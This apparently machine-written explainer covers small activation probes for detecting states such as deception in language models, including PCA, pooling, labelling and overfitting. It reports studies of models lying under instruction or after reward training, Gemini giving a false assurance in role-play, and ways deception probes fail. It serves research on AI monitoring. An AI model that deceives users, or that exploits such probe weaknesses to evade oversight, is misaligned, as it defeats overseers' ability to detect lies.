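# Low-parameter probes for detecting internal states in language model activations

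## What a probe reads and how its size is counted

A low-parameter probe is a small statistical model that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts whether the language model is in a particular state, such as deceiving its user or treating a conversation as high-stakes. To build one, researchers run the language model on a set of labelled texts, record some of the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and fit the probe to predict the labels from those numbers. The language model's weights do not change. Once the language model has processed a text, the probe may need only a few thousand multiplications to score it.

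### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, a layer has two parts. An attention module moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in, so nothing overwrites the earlier contents outright. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream: at any depth it is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers before. Writing h(l) for the vector after layer l, and leaving out some rescaling steps,

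h(l) = h(l−1) + attention output of layer l + MLP output of layer l.

The activation at layer l for a given token is this vector h(l), and d is its length. According to Elhage and colleagues, d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) probed Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers and d = 2,048. Kazei asked it 784 factual questions and saved the vector at the last token of each prompt, before the first layer and after every layer. That makes 29 vectors, or 59,392 numbers, per question, all computed before the model began its answer.

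The individual coordinates of the residual stream are not special. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices that connect to it without changing the model's behaviour. A property that the model represents may therefore lie along any direction, spread over many coordinates, so a probe has to combine coordinates to find it.

### The linear probe

A linear probe does this in the simplest way available. It multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant:

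s(h) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b, or in short s(h) = w·h + b.

For an activation with three coordinates, h = (2, −1, 0.5), a probe with weights w = (0.8, 0.3, −1) and constant b = −0.4 gives a score of 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.4. A second activation, (0.5, 1, 1), scores 0.4 + 0.3 − 1 − 0.4 = −0.7. If the probe flags every score above zero, it flags only the first. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit such a probe to yes-or-no labels, also turns the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is about 0.60 for the first activation and 0.33 for the second. The weights w define a direction in the activation space, and the points that score zero form a flat boundary at right angles to it.

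The term "probe" in this sense comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer of an image classifier, and compared these probes to thermometers that measure a network at many points without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error on held-out images fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they measured. Similar research on language had already begun. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, traces studies from 2015 onwards that tried to recover syntactic categories, sentence length and similar properties from activations.

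A successful probe shows that the property can be recovered from the activation, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues note that the information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers.

### Scoring a probe, and overfitting

Accuracy is hard to interpret when one label is much more common than the other. Of the 784 answers in Kazei's study, 549 were either refusals or wrong answers, and 73.2% of those were wrong answers. Always predicting "wrong" for these 549 is therefore right 73.2% of the time. The standard alternative is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three positives score 1.2, 0.4 and −0.1, and two negatives score 0.1 and −0.7. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the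 AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, random scores give 0.5 on average, and always predicting "wrong" gives exactly 0.5. Kazei's best probe for telling refusals from wrong answers reached 89.4% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.944.

Those figures are informative because Kazei computed them on questions held out from fitting. Training error is a probe's error on the examples used to fit it, and test error is its error on new examples. A probe has overfitted when it has learned chance patterns in its training examples that don't hold elsewhere, so its training error is low and its test error is high.

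With activations, overfitting takes no effort at all. Take 200 of them with d = 4,096, and label each +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. A linear probe that reproduces every label exactly has to satisfy 200 equations, w·h = y for each example, and it has 4,096 weights with which to do so. As long as no activation is an exact weighted sum of the others, which in practice is a safe assumption for 200 different texts, a solution exists whatever the coins came up with. In fact there are infinitely many. If H is the table with one activation per row and y the column of labels, one of them is

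w = Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹y.

The probe has zero training error, but on new examples with new coin tosses it is right half the time, and its expected AUROC is 0.5.

A linear probe on d coordinates can reproduce any labelling of d + 1 points, barring coincidences such as three points on one line. At 2(d + 1) points it can reproduce exactly half of all labellings, and with more points that fraction falls rapidly. These thresholds are 4,097 and 8,194 examples for d = 4,096, and 17 and 34 for d = 16. The chance that a linear probe on 16 coordinates could perfectly separate 200 randomly labelled examples is below one in 10³⁶.

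A probe on all 4,096 coordinates can still work when the labels are real, but a perfect training score is not evidence that it does. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of penalised linear probes, notes that in work on language models the length of the activation is often comparable to the number of labelled examples or larger. One way to avoid the problem this causes is to measure separability without fitting anything. Alongside ordinary linear probes, *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the smallest number of random dimensions in which the two classes can still be separated, partly because this measure has no fitted parameters that could inflate a high-dimensional result.

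### Why keep a probe small

The more practical of the two usual reasons for keeping a probe small is that labels are scarce. For a deception probe, someone has to judge whether the model was deceiving in each text, and a rare state may have only a few dozen genuine examples. A probe with fewer coefficients is less likely to fit chance patterns in so little data.

The other reason is that a flexible enough probe could work out the answer from raw ingredients in the activation, much as a separate classifier might from the text, so its success would be weak evidence about the language model. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, warn that if the family of possible probes is too rich, success may mainly reflect the probe's own capacity to learn. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which probes for invented references, uses a linear probe on related grounds, since a linear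 fit tests the stronger claim that a flat boundary separates the two classes. Researchers disagree about how far this argument should restrict probes.

The two reasons sometimes require different kinds of smallness. Lee and Kondor define a shallow probe as one drawn from a family with a finite number of adjustable coefficients. A linear probe on 4,096 coordinates meets this definition, but it can still memorise 200 labels assigned by coin toss.

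### The recipe: compress, expand, fit

The usual recipe has three steps. Principal component analysis (PCA), a method that uses no labels, finds the k directions along which the training activations vary most, and each activation is then described by its k positions along them: z = Vᵀ(h − μ), where μ is the average activation and the columns of V are the k directions. An optional expansion adds computed features such as the squares and products of those k numbers, giving a longer list φ(z) that allows a curved boundary. Finally a regression chooses a constant β₀ and a list of weights β that make

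average prediction error of β₀ + β·φ(z) on the training examples + λ‖β‖²

as small as possible. The last term, the ridge penalty, is λ times the sum of the squared weights, so a larger λ pulls the weights harder towards zero.

Many published probes leave out the expansion. Kazei rescales each coordinate to a common spread, keeps 16 principal components and fits a logistic regression with a ridge penalty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses the same steps to predict whether an answer is correct, but chooses both the number of components and the penalty strength from the data. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) applies PCA and then ridge regression to predict numerical quantities instead of yes-or-no labels. The idea is older than the word "probe", since Alain and Bengio describe work from 2011 in which Montavon and colleagues compressed the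 layers of an image network with kernel PCA, which has a nonlinear expansion built in, and fitted a linear classifier to the result. Montavon and colleagues kept the number of components small to avoid overfitting, and found that deeper layers needed fewer.

### Three counts of size

"Low-parameter" can refer to three different numbers, and for the same probe they can differ by a factor of thousands.

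Without a penalty, the most important parameter count for overfitting is the number of coefficients fitted to labels. A linear probe on 16 PCA components has 17 of these, 16 weights and a constant. Kazei's activations have 2,048 coordinates, so a linear probe fitted to them directly would have 2,049. He reports that using PCA raises the number of training examples per fitted parameter from 0.15 to about 19. Those ratios match his subset of 393 questions, of which about 314 are available for each fit. With all 784 questions, the PCA probe would have about 37 examples per parameter.

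The number of values stored is a matter of memory. With d = 4,096, the 16 directions alone take up 65,536 numbers, and the average activation another 4,096. Alain and Bengio had already warned that a learned projection can take more storage than the probe it serves. For a linear fit, though, none of this has to be kept. Substituting the first step of the recipe into the last gives

β₀ + β·Vᵀ(h − μ) = (Vβ)·h + (β₀ − (Vβ)·μ),

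which is an ordinary linear probe with weights Vβ and a single constant. The compressed probe folds back into one direction of 4,096 numbers plus a constant, and its scores are identical for every activation. Kazei folds his probe back in this way, undoing the rescaling as well, to get a direction in the model's own coordinates.

The folded probe has the same form as a linear probe fitted to all 4,096 coordinates, so you can't tell from the weights alone how many labels were needed to fit it. But PCA chose the 16 directions without using labels, and the labels determined only how to combine them. Labels assigned by coin toss could not have influenced the directions, and 17 coefficients are too few to fit 200 such labels.

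When a penalty limits a probe, rather than a short list of features, we can measure the probe's size by its effective degrees of freedom, the equivalent number of freely fitted coefficients. A ridge probe on all 4,096 coordinates has 4,097 coefficients whatever the value of λ, but a strong penalty stops most of them from varying independently. With 200 training examples, its effective degrees of freedom fall from 200 when the penalty is close to zero to 1 when the penalty is so strong that only the constant is left. The discussion of penalties gives the formula.

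The table applies all three counts to probes fitted by least squares to 200 examples with d = 4,096.

| Probe | Coefficients fitted to labels | Numbers stored | Effective degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no penalty | 4,097 | 4,097 | 200 |
| Linear, ridge penalty | 4,097 | 4,097 | 1 to 200, depending on λ |
| PCA to 16, linear, no penalty | 17 | 4,097 once folded | 17 |
| PCA to 16 plus all squares and products, no penalty | 153 | 69,785 | 153 |

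The probe in the last row has a curved boundary, so it cannot be reduced to a single direction. It has 153 coefficients, far fewer than 4,097, but by the rule above that is still enough to reproduce almost any random labelling of 200 examples. Without the compression, the same expansion would have needed about 8.4 million coefficients.

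## Defining the state and collecting labelled activations

To fit a probe, researchers need a table in which each row holds one text's activation, a label for the state of interest, and the text's source. The activations come directly from the language model, but the labels depend on someone's judgement, which is hard to defend for a target such as "the model is deceiving its user".

### What the label records

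Suppose a researcher instructs a model to answer questions falsely and then asks it for the capital of France. The label could record what the text says, what the researcher told the model to do, what the model did, or what the model represents internally. The probe is supposed to detect the internal representation, but nobody can observe that directly, so one of the other three has to stand in for it. They often disagree:

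| Case | Text is false | Told to lie | Contradicts its usual answer | Represents itself as deceiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to lie, answers "Lyon" | yes | yes | yes | unknown |
| Told to lie, answers "Paris" anyway | no | yes | no | unknown |
| No such instruction, wrongly believes Sydney is Australia's capital and says so | yes | no | no | unknown |

Models told to lie often answer correctly anyway. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, put 1,000 factual questions to Gemma 3 models under two system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), one asking for honest answers and one for false ones. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had answered correctly. A probe on the 4-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.998 where the model had lied and 0.999 where it hadn't. The probe was evidently detecting the instruction, or perhaps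 an intention that the instruction produced, rather than whether the model lied. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) similarly reports that the choice of system prompt explains 70.6% of the variance in the performance of deception probes, while the choice of training dataset explains 2.5%.

If two candidate labels agree on every training example, fitting a probe cannot separate them. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a small game. The system prompt states a secret value, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model's task is to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite, so on ally trials the labels for the true value and the prescribed answer are identical. Jayabahu fitted a "truth" probe on ally trials only and applied it to a Gemma-2-9B model that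 had learned through reward training to lie to every rival. At the final layer, the probe's AUROC on rival trials was 0.006, which means its ranking was almost perfectly reversed.

A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations, so they still contained information about the truth. This probe had about twice as many training examples, and since the prompt states the value, it may be reading a retained copy of the prompt.

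### Why deception is hard to label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they would need to test a deception detector. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. A poker player who bluffs is deceiving strategically, because the bluff depends on what the opponent will think. A stick insect is not, because it misleads predators simply by its shape. Nor is a dog that misleads its owner about needing the toilet, if it has only learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden and has no notion of what the owner believes.

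A single transcript rarely shows whether a model is acting out of habit, like the dog, or responding to what the other party believes, like the poker player. If the dog kept whining when its owner was openly sceptical, that would suggest a habit. Smith and colleagues propose similar experiments on language models, varying the prompt to see whether the behaviour changes with what the other party seems to believe. They suspect that a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice has only learned a reflex.

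Role-play makes deception harder to label. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model is a secret service agent who must tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a false assurance, along with stage directions about its ramrod posture and steady voice. MASK would count the answer as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed in the scene, and when they asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. Gemini may therefore have been writing a character who lies, which is different from trying to deceive the user.

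A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. On MASK, by contrast, inviting the model to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. A researcher who labels "I am Qwen" as a lie assumes that Gemini still holds the belief it expresses elsewhere, and here it may not.

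Smith and colleagues think none of the available workarounds is sufficient alone. Labels taken from a model's written reasoning are fairly safe when the model spells out a plan to deceive, but any deception it doesn't write down is labelled honest. Training a model to lie shapes its actions without guaranteeing that it holds any particular belief. Most of the probes in this section use a more modest target, known falsehood, where the model says something that contradicts what it believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) sample five answers to each question from the ordinary assistant persona, with no incentive to lie. They keep the question only if the answers agree with the facts, and call the result the model's default belief. Any later statement that contradicts it counts as a lie, even from a model playing a flat-earther. Other researchers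 can reproduce that label, but it doesn't show whether the model intended to deceive.

Even a label that describes behaviour perfectly might not correspond to any internal state. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is just an enormous lookup table, with a stored reply for every input. An observer could fairly label some of the replies as deceptive, but the storage addresses follow no pattern, so examples of some deceptive replies would not help find the others. A large linear probe could memorise these examples, as it could memorise random labels, but it would perform at chance on new ones. A milder case is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks because its search keeps finding them, though no component represents "discovered attack". Real language models are not lookup tables, and probes do generalise to some extent, so many of these labels correlate with something internal.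 Whether strategic deception has a common internal signature is an open empirical question.

### Matched pairs

Once researchers have settled on a label, they try to make sure that nothing else differs between the classes. The standard device is the matched pair, two examples that are as alike as possible except for the state. If h⁺ᵢ and h⁻ᵢ are the activations of the i-th pair, the average difference over n pairs,

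w = (1/n) Σᵢ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ),

is itself a usable probe direction, and whatever contribution the two members share cancels in the subtraction. Logistic regression does no such subtraction, but it benefits too. If every topic appears once under each label, topic alone cannot predict the label.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) built pairs for three behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and how closely the pairs match varies a good deal.

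- For deception they follow a design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The system prompt describes an honest or a deceptive assistant, and the reply is the same true fact in both, cut off five words before the end so that it could still turn out either way. Topic and length of the reply are identical by construction.
- For sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim, the user's turn is identical within a pair and only the reply differs. Some 29% of the non-sycophantic examples are agreements with users who were right, so a probe that has merely learned to spot agreement gets those wrong.
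- For high-stakes situations the two texts share a setting but not a wording. In one pair a user wants help designing a park, and in the other, help assessing whether a dam will fail.

Pairs that are less closely matched need more checking. If the urgent messages tend to be longer, a probe can score well by measuring length. Researchers should therefore compare the length distributions of the two classes and drop or rewrite examples until the distributions match. They should do the same for topics and stock phrases, especially when another language model wrote the texts.

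Instruction wording is the hardest of these problems to remove, because the instruction often creates the state. To address this, von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which following the instruction conflicts with telling the truth. In these examples, the system prompt demanded the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. They wrote both answers into the model's turn and labelled each by whether it was correct. These examples made up a third of the training data, and the rest was plain and negated statements. To test the probe, they placed true and false answers after the same persona prompt, so that the prompt gave no information about the label. On Llama 3.3 70B, their probe reached an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.885 for an earlier design with much the same data but no conflicting instructions.

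Swapping roles between paired examples also exposes a probe that relies on a feature common to both. *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of how models represent options they have not taken, uses examples in which one of two states leads to a reward and the other to a dead end. The paired example reverses which state leads to which outcome but keeps the names and the chosen action the same. A probe that relies on one of these unchanged features gives the same answer for both examples, so it gets one wrong.

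### Which layer and which tokens

Researchers usually save activations from several layers and choose among the layers later, since running the language model takes far more compute than storing vectors. The best layer depends on the target. Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 of 32 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes situations.

Within a layer, the probe should read the tokens where the state is expected to appear. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio excluded the system prompt, which contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", and read only the unfinished reply, which was 7 of 56 tokens in one example. In the high-stakes data, they also dropped the formatting tokens that the chat template adds to every conversation, which made up 53% of the tokens and diluted the signal. Even when the system prompt is excluded, the reply can still carry a trace of the instruction because, as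 *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes, each activation contains information from the tokens before it.

### Pooling

A reply of T tokens gives T activations, h₁ to h_T, and the probe has to return one score. With the weights w and constant b of a linear probe, the simplest options are

- last token: s = w·h_T + b
- mean: s = w·(h₁ + … + h_T)/T + b
- maximum: s = the largest of the token scores w·h_t + b.

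If four tokens score 0.1, 0.2, 3.0 and −0.1, last-token pooling gives −0.1, mean pooling 0.8 and maximum pooling 3.0. For a linear probe, averaging the activations gives the same result as averaging the scores. This is not true for a probe that uses squares or products, because the square of an average is not the average of the squares.

"Max pooling" can also mean taking the maximum of each coordinate separately. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) uses this version. The resulting vector may not resemble any single token's activation, and it depends on an arbitrary choice of axes because the coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. The method still did best on two of the study's three text-scoring tasks, while last-token pooling beat it on the third.

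An attention probe learns which tokens to weight. It has one vector q that decides how much each token counts and another, v, that scores it:

a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σᵤ exp(q·hᵤ),  s = Σ_t a_t (v·h_t).

The weights a_t are positive and add up to 1. If the four tokens above have q·h_t equal to 0, 0, 2 and 0, the third receives a weight of 0.71 and the pooled score is 2.15. When q is zero, every token counts equally and the result is mean pooling. When q is a very large multiple of v, nearly all the weight falls on the highest-scoring token and the result is close to maximum pooling. With d = 4,096, a single attention head has 8,192 coefficients, twice as many as a linear probe. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found this single-headed form among the best for its task.

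EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested whether the extra coefficients help on a wider range of tasks. Its version of the probe allows several heads and gives each a learned weighting towards early or late tokens, so eight heads at d = 4,096 would need 65,544 coefficients. The researchers took activations from three layers each of Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. They used a group of text-classification tasks, such as recognising jailbreak attempts or sorting news stories, and a collection of datasets from earlier work called Neurons in a Haystack. They held out 20% of each dataset for testing and chose the penalty by cross-validation.

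Mean pooling generally beat last-token pooling on the classification tasks but did worse on Neurons in a Haystack. Attention probes with eight heads beat mean pooling on most of the classification tasks, while those with one head had mixed results. On Neurons in a Haystack, even eight heads were not clearly better than last-token pooling, although last-token pooling is a special case of EleutherAI's attention probe. The researchers trained the attention probes with AdamW, but mean probes improved when they switched from AdamW to LBFGS, so using AdamW for both would have made attention probes look better by comparison. EleutherAI concludes that attention probes are mostly comparable to whichever simple method suits the dataset.

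The best type of probe for a dataset depends largely on where in the text the evidence appears. Bajwa and Poesio tested their high-stakes probes on real conversations from outside the training data. Logistic regression with mean pooling reached an AUROC of 0.774 and the attention probe reached 0.755, while both last-token probes stayed below 0.69. For sycophancy, last-token probes did better than the others, and the best reached 0.879 on unfamiliar arithmetic questions. The sycophantic and candid replies followed the same template and differed only near the end, so averaging diluted the one informative word with shared text.

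Learned pooling can also do worse than a plain average. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention pooling had a much lower AUROC than mean pooling, especially on long replies, and rebalancing the classes did not close the gap. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long texts. Its alternatives use either each head's highest-scoring token or the highest attention-weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens.

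Token selection and pooling should be the same in training and in use. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token, then scored every token with them and kept the maximum score. AUROC fell in every case. This doesn't show that maximum pooling is worse in general, because the directions weren't fitted for it.

### How many examples

A probe needs enough training examples that it is unlikely to fit them by chance. A few dozen are too few, even for a linear probe on 16 dimensions.

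Testing needs examples too. If a probe's scores are unrelated to the labels, its AUROC on n₊ positives and n₋ negatives scatters around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋)).

The AUROC of a probe that performs at chance has a standard deviation of 0.04 when the test set has 100 positive and 100 negative examples. With ten of each, the standard deviation is 0.13, so a useless probe will quite often score above 0.6. Raising the negatives to 1,000 while keeping ten positives only lowers the standard deviation to 0.09.

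More data of the wrong kind doesn't help much. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier lie detectors. The one with the most training data (129,776 responses) scored 0.901 when true and false answers shared a persona prompt. Their own probe, trained on elementary facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, scored 0.976.

Rare states yield thousands of negative examples but only a handful of positives. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) asked whether to use all the negatives or only as many as there are positives. They tested this on two tasks, detecting spam in the Enron email collection from the activations of Gemma-2-9b and detecting dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B to MASK prompts. In both tasks, they kept only examples where the model appeared to know the right answer.

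The study compared 13 probes: linear probes, cosine-similarity probes and probes on sparse-autoencoder features, each with four ways of pooling, plus an attention probe. A cosine-similarity probe fits no weights and checks whether an activation points more towards the average positive or the average negative. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that re-expresses an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero, and these probes used 1,024 of those features. Imbalanced training used 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for MASK. The linear and autoencoder probes gave the rare class extra weight, so with three positive examples, each spam email counted about 583 times as much as a legitimate one.

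Tyagi and Heimersheim report both AUROC and recall at a 1% false-positive rate, which is the share of positives a probe detects when its threshold is set to flag 1% of negatives. The table gives the average change from using all the negatives, for the five probes with the highest AUROC.

| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
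| Enron spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS spam, after training on Enron | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| SMS spam, after training on Enron | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Extra negatives are therefore most useful when positives are scarcest, and the benefit largely disappears when the test messages come from another source. These averages cover only the five best probes, so a typical probe may gain less. Tyagi and Heimersheim also used GPT-4o-mini to write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the real examples would have. Performance fell at ten or twenty times the original number, apparently because the probes learned the style of the synthetic emails.

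Tyagi and Heimersheim use fixed settings for their main results, reasoning that someone with three positives cannot spare any for tuning. For a supplementary set of results, they choose the penalty by cross-validation, but they take the tuning examples from a separate balanced pool and leave them out of the stated count. A probe listed there as trained on three positives therefore relied on more than three. These results show what a probe could achieve with good settings, but not that three labelled examples are enough to find those settings. They also acknowledge that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model.

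### Splitting by scenario or source

Labelled datasets often contain near-copies, such as paraphrases, several samples from one prompt, or synthetic variants of one email. A random split puts near-copies of the same text in both the training and test sets. Suppose a dataset has 200 scenarios with five paraphrases each, and each scenario's label is chosen by coin toss. After a random 80/20 split, about 99.8% of the test texts have at least one sibling in the training set. If paraphrases have similar activations, a probe with enough coefficients can memorise the scenarios and reach a test AUROC close to 1, even though the labels are random. If all five paraphrases of each scenario stay on the same side of the split, the expected AUROC is 0.5. For evaluating the probe, the 1,000 texts count as only 200 independent examples.

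Matched pairs can cause the opposite error. If one member of a pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe that has memorised the topic will tend to mislabel the test example, and the test score will be too low. Bajwa and Poesio avoid both problems when probing for deception by holding out 20% of the facts instead of 20% of the rows, and they also keep pairs together during cross-validation.

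The general way to do this is to give every row a group identifier during collection and assign whole groups to training, tuning or testing. The group should be the largest unit within which texts resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the state. This unit may be a fact, a scenario, a prompt template or a whole source dataset. Synthetic examples belong in the same group as the real ones they came from. Jayabahu split the main experiments at random and warns that the same prompt configurations may recur on both sides of the split. In a separate test, where the model had to work out the secret value itself, he fitted a probe on two of four prompt templates and scored it on the other two. The AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98 from layer 28 onwards.

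## Reducing activations to a few dimensions

After pooling, each text in the table is still a vector of thousands of numbers, and there may be only a few hundred texts. PCA shortens the vectors by keeping only the k directions along which they vary most. This assumes that the state of interest shows up in those directions, which is often true. But activations also vary for reasons unrelated to the state, and that variation can take up the first few directions.

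### PCA step by step

PCA starts from a table of n training activations, one per row.

1. Centre the data by computing the average activation μ and subtracting it from every row.
2. Decide whether to standardise, which means dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation so that all coordinates have the same spread.
3. Decompose the resulting table X into X = USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. The columns of V are directions at right angles to one another, sorted by how much the data vary along them. The variance along the j-th is sⱼ²/(n − 1), where sⱼ is the j-th diagonal entry of S.
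4. Keep the first k columns of V and drop the rest.
5. Project each activation onto them, z = Vᵀ(h − μ). If step 2 rescaled the coordinates, divide h − μ by the same standard deviations first.

After centring, 200 activations span at most 199 directions, so k cannot exceed 199 however long the activations are.

Researchers should compute the average, the standard deviations and the directions from the training examples only, then apply them unchanged to the test examples. Kazei, for example, recomputes all three within every fold of cross-validation.

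### When the label varies less than everything else

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. The first, a, is unrelated to the label. It might reflect the topic, and it is normally distributed with variance 100. The second, b, is +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the classes are the same size, b has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

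The first principal component is a, which accounts for 100/101.25, or 98.8%, of the total variance. A probe on that component alone has an AUROC of 0.5. With both components, the probe can use b, and its AUROC is

Φ(gap between class averages / (√2 × noise)) = Φ(2 / (√2 × 0.5)) = Φ(2.83) ≈ 0.998,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rule such as "keep enough components to explain 95% of the variance" would have thrown the label away. PCA ranks directions by their total variance, but how well a direction separates the classes depends on the gap between the classes relative to the noise along it.

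Standardising helps in this example. It gives both coordinates a variance of 1, and since they are unrelated, the data should vary equally in every direction. In a finite sample, the coordinates will still have some small correlation r. However small r is, the two components are then the sum and difference of the coordinates, with variances 1 + r and 1 − r. The first component therefore mixes topic and label equally, and its AUROC is about 0.88.

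That improvement depends on the nuisance lying along a single coordinate. If the same data is rotated by 45°, both coordinates have a variance of 50.6, so dividing them by their standard deviations does not change their relative sizes. The first component is again the nuisance, with an AUROC of 0.5. Since the coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, a researcher cannot count on a nuisance lining up with one of them.

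### Random directions and directions learned from labels

The simplest alternative to PCA is random projection, which describes each d-dimensional activation by its positions along k random directions. If these directions are at right angles to one another, they keep on average k/d of the squared distance between the class averages. With d = 4,096 and k = 128, that is 1/32 of the squared distance, or about 18% of the distance itself. If the noise is equal in every direction, an AUROC of 0.998 in the full space falls to about 0.69 after projection.

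The other option is to use the labels to choose the directions, for instance by fitting a linear classifier to all the coordinates and keeping the direction of its weights. The table shows how well a single dimension performs under each method in the two-coordinate example, given plenty of data.

| How the dimension is chosen | Nuisance lies along one coordinate | Same data rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
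| PCA | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standardising, then PCA | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Random direction (median) | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Linear classifier fitted to the labels | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Learning the direction from labels is clearly best with two coordinates, but with 4,096 coordinates and 200 examples, this method can find a direction that fits even random labels exactly. A probe that uses such a direction may appear to have only two coefficients, a weight and a constant, but the labels also determined the direction's 4,096 coefficients. Finding the direction is part of fitting the probe, so it has to be repeated inside every training fold.

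*A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) gives an idea of how many labels a learned subspace can use. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router in each layer sends every token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Javat and Kazakov built models with 16 experts per layer from the small open models SmolLM2 and Gemma, and gave the routers a running record of 128 numbers that passes from layer to layer. They then trained probes to predict which expert a router one, four or eight layers later would rank first.

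One set of probes read the 128-number record, and another read a 128-dimensional subspace of the ordinary activations, which have 576 or 640 coordinates. The subspace consisted of the directions spanned by the weights of a linear classifier fitted to all the coordinates, plus enough orthogonal directions to bring the total to 128. Because the classifier had 16 experts to distinguish, at most 16 of the 128 directions can have come from the labels.

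With 10,000 training examples, the learned subspace reached 77.8% accuracy on the SmolLM2-based models and 78.2% on the Gemma-based ones. With a million examples, it reached 83.4% and 84.1%. The 128-number record that the models already kept improved much less, from 79.3% to 81.2% on SmolLM2 and from about 75% to 77.4% on Gemma. On SmolLM2, this record was therefore more accurate than the learned subspace with 10,000 examples but less accurate with a million. On Gemma, the learned subspace was more accurate throughout. Even the smallest of these training sets is far larger than most labelled deception datasets.

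Lee and Kondor compared PCA, random projection and a label-learned subspace to find out which best preserves a probe when it moves from one model to another. They used synthetic data, in which they could control the nuisance. Two artificial activation spaces, with 64 and 128 coordinates, stood in for the two models. Each activation combined an eight-dimensional concept vector shared by both spaces, up to 56 dimensions of nuisance specific to its own space, and a little noise.

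They trained five probes in the first space, stacked their weights into a matrix, and used singular value decomposition to extract the directions they span. They then aligned the two spaces using 5,000 unlabelled pairs of activations. The table gives the balanced accuracy after transfer, which is the average of the accuracies on positives and negatives, so chance is 0.5. A "covered" concept is a new one that lies within the span of the five probes.

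| What the transfer keeps | Covered, no nuisance | Covered, 56 nuisance dimensions | Not covered, no nuisance | Not covered, 56 nuisance dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.996 | 0.573 | 0.996 | 0.585 |
| Random directions | 0.927 | 0.574 | 0.903 | 0.567 |
| Span of the five probes | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.484 | 0.519 |
| All coordinates | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.989 |

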